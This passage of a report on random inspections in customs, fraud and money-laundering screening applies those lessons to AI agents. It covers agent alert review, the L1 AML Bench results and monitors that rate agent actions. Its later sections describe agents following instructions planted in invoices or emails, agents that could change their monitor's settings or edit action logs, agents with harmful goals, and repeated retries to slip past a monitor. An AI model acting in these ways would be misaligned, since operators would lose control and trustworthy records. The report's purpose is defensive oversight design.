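ADAPT was especially useful for importers whom customs had not seen before. In country T, it collected 13.2% of the possible extra tax from new importers, compared with 1.1% for the system without exploration. It could still miss a smuggler who hides cocaine in an established company's usual cargo, because it explores more only when declarations change, and these declarations would look the same as before.

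### Are the assumptions realistic?

The alert models assume a very well-informed attacker. In the model by Tong and colleagues, the attacker knows the defender's policy and sees which alerts are waiting and which ones staff have investigated. Few real criminals know this much, although Davy de Valk came close when he monitored how Rotterdam scanned containers. The researchers made this assumption for safety, because a less informed attacker can only do worse against the same policy.

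The newer method prepares for the worst case, however, which makes it less effective against simpler fraudsters. When the simulated fraudster just chose the most damaging attacks, the older method, by Yan and colleagues, beat the newer one by 8 to 13%. A cleverer fraudster could make the older method's results nearly 18% worse. A bank that mostly faces simpler fraudsters might reasonably prefer the older method.

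According to *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025), game theorists have designed random security policies that work even when the defender announces them. But these policies are hard to apply because so little is known about how adversaries value the possible outcomes. For example, a launderer who fears prison and one who fears only losing an account would respond differently to the same policy.

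Misjudging the attacker's budget seems to matter less. When Tong and colleagues tested real budgets up to 50% above or below the defender's estimate, the fraud results were less than 10% worse. A more serious problem is that the defender must know every type of attack in advance. The researchers removed one of eight attack types from the network experiment because it raised no alerts, so no choice of alerts could have caught it. This was sensible for comparing policies, but it excluded the kind of blind spot that let the jewellery companies move millions through TD.

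The customs experiments have the opposite weakness, since their importers do not react. The declarations date from a time when customs inspected nearly everything. If customs really cut inspections to 10%, importers who had been honest out of fear might start to cheat, and others might copy whatever got through. *Adapting to Concept Drift in Credit Card Transaction Data Streams* partly addresses this weakness. It tested exploratory checks on real card transactions and on simulated fraudsters who changed their behaviour to avoid detection. These checks outperformed commonly used models that do not keep learning, particularly when fraud patterns changed.

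All these models also rely on honest and competent inspectors. The alert models assume that an inspector who opens an alert from an attack always detects the attack, and the customs software treats every inspection result as correct. In the airport model, if secondary screening is no better than primary screening, *p*₂ equals *p*₁ and random searches achieve nothing, however many there are. Kim and colleagues' customs software uses an importer's past violations to estimate its risk, so an inspector who takes bribes to report no fraud would also lower the software's estimate of that importer's risk.

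Assigning inspectors at random might help, but people in Madagascar bypassed it. Customs would also need a different team to repeat some inspections and compare the results.

### The cost of random checks

The main objection to random checks is that most of them find nothing. *When does poor governance presage biosecurity risk?* (2017) gives an example from border inspections for pests and other biological hazards. Over four years, inspectors checked 4,623 shipments of cashews and found a problem in 59, or one for every 78 inspections. For kiwi fruit, they needed only about two inspections per find. The paper also describes inspection plans in which the inspection rate for each type of import depends on its recent record. Earlier studies had found that such plans missed less than random sampling and needed fewer inspections per find.

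This is a good argument for checking kiwi fruit more often, but a weaker one for ignoring cashews. Smugglers, unlike pests, study inspection records, and de Valk sold exactly this kind of information. The number of inspections per find also leaves out deterrence. Cashew importers may be careful partly because they expect an inspection, so even a low inspection rate can be worthwhile. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare evasion, cites research that puts the most profitable inspection rate on public transport at 3.4 to 4.0% of passengers, but warns that passengers can spot visible inspectors and avoid them.

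Screeners also lose less by making random checks than it appears if those checks replace the least useful of their other inspections. When Kim and colleagues gave up a tenth of their risk-based inspections, they dropped the lowest-scoring goods among those the software would have chosen, so customs still inspected the most suspicious ones.

Customs could save further effort by making random checks more likely for riskier cases, but it can take this too far. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* cites an analysis by Press (2009), who found that checking everyone with equal probability works better than some kinds of risk weighting, because weighted checks keep returning to the same people. Suppose officers are looking for one smuggler among *N* regular travellers and keep no record of whom they have cleared. If traveller *i* is the smuggler with probability *p*ᵢ and each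 check picks that traveller with probability *q*ᵢ, the expected number of checks is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

If officers pick travellers with equal probability and can pick the same person again, they need *N* checks on average to find one offender among *N* travellers. Making the checks proportional to risk also takes *N* checks on average, and steeper weighting takes more. The average is lowest when checks are proportional to the square root of the risk, so that a traveller who is 100 times as risky gets ten times as many checks. Officers who keep good records can avoid much of the repeated checking of innocent travellers.

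The proportional selection that Revelas and colleagues recommend for insurance claims is meant instead to train the software to recognize fraud. They have not yet proved that the software always learns the right pattern.

According to *Beyond Ads* (2021), the US tax authority audits between 0.5 and 1.1% of individual returns a year and has to use those audits both to raise revenue and to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Auditing suspicious returns raises the most money but provides little information about the rest, so tax agencies often use random samples for the estimate.

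A random sample reveals more when the crime is more common. In country T, 1,000 random inspections would find about 80 frauds, enough to estimate the fraud rate to within about two percentage points and give the software new examples. In the invented bank from the first section, 1,000 random reviews of unflagged transactions would probably find none of the 400 illicit ones. The bank could then conclude with 95% confidence only that it was missing fewer than about 3,000 illicit transactions. For money laundering, small random samples are therefore better for catching customers who come back hundreds of times than for measuring what the software misses.

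## What carries over to AI agents that decide what people see

In models of limited inspection, reviewers have more alerts than they can read. Some financial firms are trying to overcome that limit with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out a task in several steps and use tools such as customer databases. An agent can open every alert, but if people read only the cases it passes on, they never see the ones it rates low-risk, as was true with the older software.

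### AI agents in alert review

In four lines of business, the financial products company Alviere uses an agent made by the software firm Hawk. According to Hawk, the agent reads each alert, gathers information about the customer, and assesses where the money came from and whether the activity fits the customer's profile. It also investigates the other parties to the transactions. These steps follow Alviere's existing policies.

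Alviere tested the agent on alerts that its analysts had already decided. FinTech Global's *Hawk’s AI agent matches analyst accuracy in AML reviews* reports that the agent escalated every alert the analysts had confirmed as genuine and recommended closing 98% of those they had ruled false.

The perfect score is more reassuring if the test contained many genuine alerts. An agent that misses one genuine alert in ten would have about a 12% chance of catching all of them in a batch of 20, but almost no chance in a batch of 300. The test also treats the analysts' decisions as correct. Reviewers at the invented bank wrongly cleared 180 illicit alerts. An agent that closed 98% of the alerts they had cleared would probably repeat about 176 of those mistakes, and each would count as a success in the test.

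*How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports that FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time needed to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering. *What ‘bank-grade’ agentic AI really means*, by the vendor Bretton, promises "up to 100% automation" of the first review of sanctions and watchlist alerts. For other alerts, it describes analysts judging a finished summary with links to the evidence instead of spending an hour assembling data. A person still makes the decision, but an analyst who reads only the summary will not notice a payment that it leaves out.

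### What supervisors require before software closes an alert

The main US anti-money-laundering duties fall on the bank, whether a person or software closes the alert. FinCEN restated them in its October 2026 order against Bank of America. A bank must monitor its customers continuously and have its anti-money-laundering program independently tested. It must report a transaction that has no apparent lawful purpose if it knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts". A bank that lets an AI agent close alerts therefore needs to be able to show that the agent examined those facts.

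Bank of America admitted violations that lasted from at least 2018 to July 2025. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* describes the settlement as a warning to firms that lack empowered investigators and proper oversight of their monitoring software.

A smaller case directly involves the automated closure of alerts. In May 2026 the OCC (2026) announced an order against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, whose clients include the payments company Wise. OCC's *Consent Order* describes an automated triage system that closed "a very high percentage" of its alerts. Faults in the system's logic, data and methods led it to close some alerts that should have gone on for further review. The bank's internal auditor had failed to identify weaknesses in the program.

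The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings, and a spokesperson told American Banker that repairs were well under way (*Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*). The OCC objected to the system's faults but did not forbid automated closure. It ordered the bank to employ enough trained staff and to hire an outside consultant to search for crime the bank had failed to report. If the bank rejects the consultant's advice to file a report, the consultant must list the case and the bank's reasons, and the OCC gets a copy. Such a rule would have made it harder for U.S. Bank's managers to hide their test results.

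US guidance on how to test an agent is thin. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance from three bank regulators in April. It withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and excluded generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance is not enforceable even for the older models it covers. The regulators plan to ask the industry for information about AI.

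The same month, FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programs. They would keep the requirement for independent testing, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), and would encourage banks to consider tools such as generative AI. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that FinCEN would also have to consider whether a bank uses AI effectively when deciding on enforcement against it. That could be a good incentive if "effectively" means that somebody has checked the closed alerts, but Community Federal's system might have qualified if it only means closing alerts faster.

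Sayari (2026) interprets the European Union's new anti-money-laundering framework as requiring a trail that regulators can follow from each alert to its outcome. On this reading, the trail must lead to original sources, such as company registers, rather than to an analyst's notes, and the AI's outputs must be explainable. Sayari sells data on companies and their owners, so a strict reading suits its business. In Britain, the NatWest case suggests that a bank would struggle to blame its software, because the offences do not require intent.

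### L1 AML Bench

On the best available benchmark, current AI models are not ready to close money-laundering alerts alone. In December, *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reported results from L1 AML Bench, which tested 14 leading models on 79 first-line investigations of these alerts. A model passed an investigation only if it made the right escalation decision and produced an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny. Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 43%. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40%, Claude Opus 5.5 37%, GPT-6 Astra 34% and GPT-6.1 Sol 33%.

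The models reached the same decision as human analysts in 65% of attempts, but they also gave adequate reasons and kept an adequate record in fewer than half of those (28% of all attempts). For cases with ten or more other parties, the average pass rate was 13%, and every model failed 24 of the 79 cases.

The agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of cases. If 2 to 10% of ordinary alerts end in a report, as Swift estimates, a program that closed every alert would agree with the analysts at least 90% of the time and catch nobody. The types of error are more informative. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they wrongly flagged harmless activity, and no reviewer will see a missed escalation. For 11 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgment rather than wrong data, so better data would not fix most of them.

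Bretton, the company that offers to automate sanctions reviews, made the benchmark. It promises banks half the usual price per case in *AI-native managed services for AML*, and low scores for general-purpose models could help it sell a product built for the task. But Cove Labs, which evaluates AI models, got similar results when it gave models from four providers 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best models got a third of the risk ratings wrong, according to O'Donoghue's *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*.

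A bank might get better results by configuring an agent carefully. Taktile (2026) tested agents that search for bad press about businesses and found that changing the search strategy alone moved performance by ten percentage points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst models. Careful configuration may partly explain why Alviere's agent did so much better than the models in the benchmark. Alviere's agent also worked on the company's own alerts. The published results cover only the agent's decisions, not whether its records were good enough.

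Every model in L1 AML Bench was tested on the same 79 cases, and Randall mentions none in which a launderer changed tactics in response to a model's decisions. The pass rates therefore measure how models handle a fixed set of alerts. They could fall if launderers learned which explanations an agent accepts, just as the invented bank's catch fell when criminals found a good cover story.

### When the agent acts instead of investigating

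Other agents do work that somebody has to check. A purchasing agent might compare suppliers, place orders and pay invoices, while a coding agent edits files and runs commands. The agent would save little time if a person had to approve every step, so a second program can rate each action, let the low-risk ones go ahead and hold the rest for an employee. As in a bank, a harmful action gets through if the software fails to flag it or the employee approves it.

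In an invented example, a purchasing agent takes 10,000 actions in a week and the second program holds 300 of them, 12 of which are harmful. One employee reads all 300, stops nine of the harmful ones and approves the other 291. Another reads none of them and stops nine at random. Both employees have an approval rate of 97%, but the one who doesn't read will probably stop one harmful action or none. A high approval rate can mean that the agent is reliable or that nobody is reading the requests, and the company has to recheck some approvals to find out which.

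OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives a worked example of a more cautious arrangement for bank alerts. The agent can read information but not change it. It proposes an assessment, ordinary code checks its claims against calculations, and a qualified person makes the decision. This design suits an investigation, where the bank mainly wants an opinion, better than it suits purchasing, where a company uses an agent so that employees do not have to decide on every order.

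### Sampling low-risk verdicts

Checking a sample of the cases that software has passed is as useful for agents as for banks, and often easier. An agent's operator can record everything the agent read and did, so a reviewer can examine an action without asking a customer for documents. But a payment may be impossible to recover by the time anybody checks it, so the company could hold a random sample of irreversible actions for review. If 500 of the purchasing agent's weekly actions were irreversible, holding 5% would mean 25 extra reviews a week, or about eight hours' work at 20 minutes each.

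Acting on what the sample shows is harder. More than a decade after U.S. Bank, Merrill Lynch, a broker owned by Bank of America, had the same problem. According to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, Merrill relied on software that grouped related warnings and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more. The warnings included referrals from employees, so a low score could prevent anyone from investigating a suspicion that an employee had already reported.

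Merrill and Bank of America regularly sampled the groups below the threshold of 20. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some of these groups would often lead to a suspicious activity report, sometimes more often than groups above the threshold. The firms did not lower the threshold until December 2023. Merrill failed to report suspicious activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars and agreed to pay $7.5 million, without admitting the findings.

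U.S. Bank stopped its tests, and Merrill kept testing but did not change its threshold for more than three and a half years. A company that samples its agents' actions should therefore decide beforehand which results will require a change. For example, it could require the program to hold more actions if reviewers object to more than one in 200 of those it let through.

### Permissions that expire

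When people tell an agent not to ask again, they give it a standing clearance. An employee might let a purchasing agent pay a supplier without approval, and that permission could still apply after the supplier's bank details change. Fraudsters used a similar gap in the disaster loan program by switching bank accounts after screening. The permission should lapse when the account changes, when the payments become much larger, or when the company replaces the model behind the agent.

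This lesson carries over well because many of the relevant changes to an AI agent are easy to detect. NatWest would have had to infer from transactions that its gold dealer had started handling cash differently, but a company's own systems can record when somebody installs a new model or gives the agent access to another database.

If permissions expired too often, employees would soon start renewing them without reviewing them. Renewing 600 a month at five minutes each, for example, would take 50 hours. Having most permissions expire when the facts behind them change would avoid much of that work.

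At Merrill, if a group of warnings had not reached the threshold after 13 months, the software retired the oldest ones without anyone having investigated them. It could therefore keep dropping the older evidence against someone whose activity stayed mildly suspicious for years. An agent's monitor could have the same flaw if it evaluated each session separately and discarded earlier warnings. Keeping unresolved warnings takes little storage and would let a later reviewer see how many there had been.

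### Separating who acts from who rates

NatWest's investigators relied on a relationship manager to explain the activity of his own customer. A purchasing agent that rates the risk of its own orders is in a similar position to that manager. The company can have another program rate the orders, but if both programs use the same model, they are less independent than they appear. The arrangement may then resemble the shared logins at Rotterdam customs, where one person could have supplied two approvals.

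The rating program should at least have its own access rights and instructions, and get its facts directly from the company's records, not the acting agent's description. Using a different model from the acting agent's would probably help further. Even then, a person needs to check some of the ratings, because two programs can produce the same wrong answer.

Separation also matters among the people in charge. A manager rewarded for fast purchasing has a reason to set a lenient threshold, just as executives at TD had a reason to avoid new rules that would produce more alerts. Someone else should therefore set the threshold and receive the sampling results. This advice applies whether or not the software is an AI agent.

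### Protecting the record of verdicts

Comparing two lists exposed the declarations that Madagascar's IT staff had withheld from GasyNet. A company can likewise compare the list of its agents' actions that reached its bank, files or suppliers with the list of actions its rating program received, and look for any missing from the second. The check needs few enough resources to run every hour, but it works only if the acting agent cannot edit either list.

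An agent's account of its own work is also weak evidence. If the agent writes that it checked a company register, the operator can verify this in the log of the register's website or database. But the log proves only that the agent opened the register, and the poor records in L1 AML Bench suggest that reviewers should check both the log and the agent's conclusion.

The operator has to control who can read the verdicts as well as who can change them. Davy de Valk used scanning histories to recommend importers that customs rarely inspected. A record of everything a monitor has let through would be equally useful to someone looking for its gaps, including an outsider who had taken control of an agent that can read the record.

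### Fitting alerts to risk instead of staff

U.S. Bank set its alert limits to suit a small staff. A bank could avoid that by lowering its thresholds and having an AI agent read the extra alerts. Suppose the invented bank flags 90% of illicit transactions instead of 60%, but also flags 20% of legitimate ones instead of 2%. An agent reads all the alerts first and closes 98% of those on legitimate transactions, the rate in Alviere's test. People read the rest and still act on 70% of the alerts on illicit transactions that reach them.

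| Invented bank | No agent | Agent passes on every illicit alert | Agent passes on half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts raised | 20,580 | 200,700 | 200,700 |
| Alerts that people read | 20,580 | 4,896 | 4,446 |
| Illicit transactions caught | 420 | 630 | 315 |

With a good agent, the bank catches 50% more criminals while its staff read less than a quarter as many alerts. The gain in criminals caught disappears if the agent misses more than a third of the illicit alerts. Managers might not notice, because nearly the same number of alerts reach staff in the last two columns. If criminals learned to write explanations that made the agent pass on only 5% of illicit alerts, the bank would catch about 30 criminals.

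The lesson therefore carries over, but detection is now limited by how many genuine alerts the agent misses rather than how many alerts people can read. A bank can estimate the number missed by having people review a random sample of the alerts the agent closed, but it has to keep enough staff to do this. A bank that uses the agent mainly to cut costs, which was also TD's aim in keeping its budget flat, will be tempted to dismiss the people who could find the agent's errors.

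### Copies of one model share errors

A large bank has many analysts, who differ in experience and in how suspicious they are. NatWest's investigators kept clearing the gold dealer, but one who was looking at a wig supplier reported the dealer. If a single model had reviewed both customers, it might have cleared the dealer again. When one copy of a model accepts a launderer's explanation, the other copies usually will too.

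L1 AML Bench offers some evidence that even different models fail on the same cases. If each of the 14 models had passed 28% of the cases and their failures were unrelated, the chance that all of them would fail a given case is

$$(1 - 0.28)^{14} \approx 1\%$$

or less than one case in 79. Even if every case were as hard as those with ten or more other parties, all the models would fail about 11. They failed 24. Some of these failures may concern the written record rather than the decision, and a few cases may have a faulty official answer. But the number is large enough to make it risky to assume that a second model will catch what the first one missed.

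Shared errors also affect quality control. Bretton says that firms which review alerts for banks typically sample 5 to 15% of cases, whereas it offers quality control on all of them. Whether checking every case works better depends on who or what does the checking. Suppose an agent wrongly closes 100 of 10,000 alerts. A second copy of the agent rechecks all 10,000 but repeats 90 of the mistakes, so it finds ten. A person who rereads a random 1,000 and spots 70% of the mistakes finds about seven. Scaling up the person's result gives an estimate of at least 70 errors overall, compared with ten from the full recheck.

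### Trials can be cheap and fast

Software can make hundreds of attempts in an afternoon, far more than the 38 applications that one person filed for disaster loans. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly rated low-risk, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 will succeed.

Agents do not always give the same answer twice, which makes retrying more useful to an adversary. Taktile's agent was 83% consistent when it searched for bad press about the same business several times. Taktile compares this with the disagreement between senior analysts, so people are no more consistent. But somebody would notice if a customer asked 300 analysts for an opinion, while 300 requests to an agent might go unnoticed.

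Defenders can remove much of the advantage by linking related attempts. If the program sends a case to a person after three refusals and blocks further tries, the chance of success in this example falls to about 3%. This only works if the program recognises a reworded request as the same one. The SBA's duplicate check often failed to do this for loan applications.

A defender can also repeat the review, which helps if the agent's errors vary between runs. An agent that wrongly clears a case in a random 10% of its runs would clear it three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. But if the agent wrongly clears the same 10% of cases in every run, repeating the review won't catch any of them.

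### Text in a case can influence the reader

The text of a case can sway an AI agent, just as a familiar word in a company's name reassured TD's investigators. A language model may also follow an instruction in an invoice or email that it was only supposed to read. A customer who writes the payment reference or supplies the documents therefore has some influence over the agent that reviews the case.

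In OpenAI's example, the agent has read-only tools and its factual claims are checked by ordinary code, which limits the damage. The code check would catch an agent that misstated how much cash a customer had deposited. It would have been less useful against Fowler Oldfield, which gave a false explanation for real deposits.

A bank can go further by refusing to close an alert on the customer's word alone and requiring evidence the customer did not write, such as the age of the receiving account or another bank's records. This is good advice for human reviewers too, but it matters more for agents because the same text can influence every copy of the agent that reads it.

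### When the agent is the party to check

In most bank cases, the criminal was a customer and the screening software had no part in the crime. A company using a purchasing or coding agent is also screening for the agent's own mistakes and for any harmful goals it may have acquired in training or from someone else's instructions. The closest comparison is with the insiders at Rotterdam and Toamasina who controlled the screening. An agent that can change its monitor's settings has similar control, so its operator should not give it that access.

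Some of the evidence about random checks applies less well to AI agents. In the airport model, searches prevented attacks partly because attackers feared failure. A launderer may also fear prison, but it is uncertain whether the threat of a shutdown would deter an agent, and a company should not rely on that threat. Random checks would still find some harmful actions, even if they deterred none.

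A company can also run its agent on thousands of invented orders, changing one detail at a time to find out when it makes a harmful choice. This is an advantage over banks, which can't make a launderer repeat a deposit under different circumstances. The results are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real work, so the company would still need to check a sample of that work.
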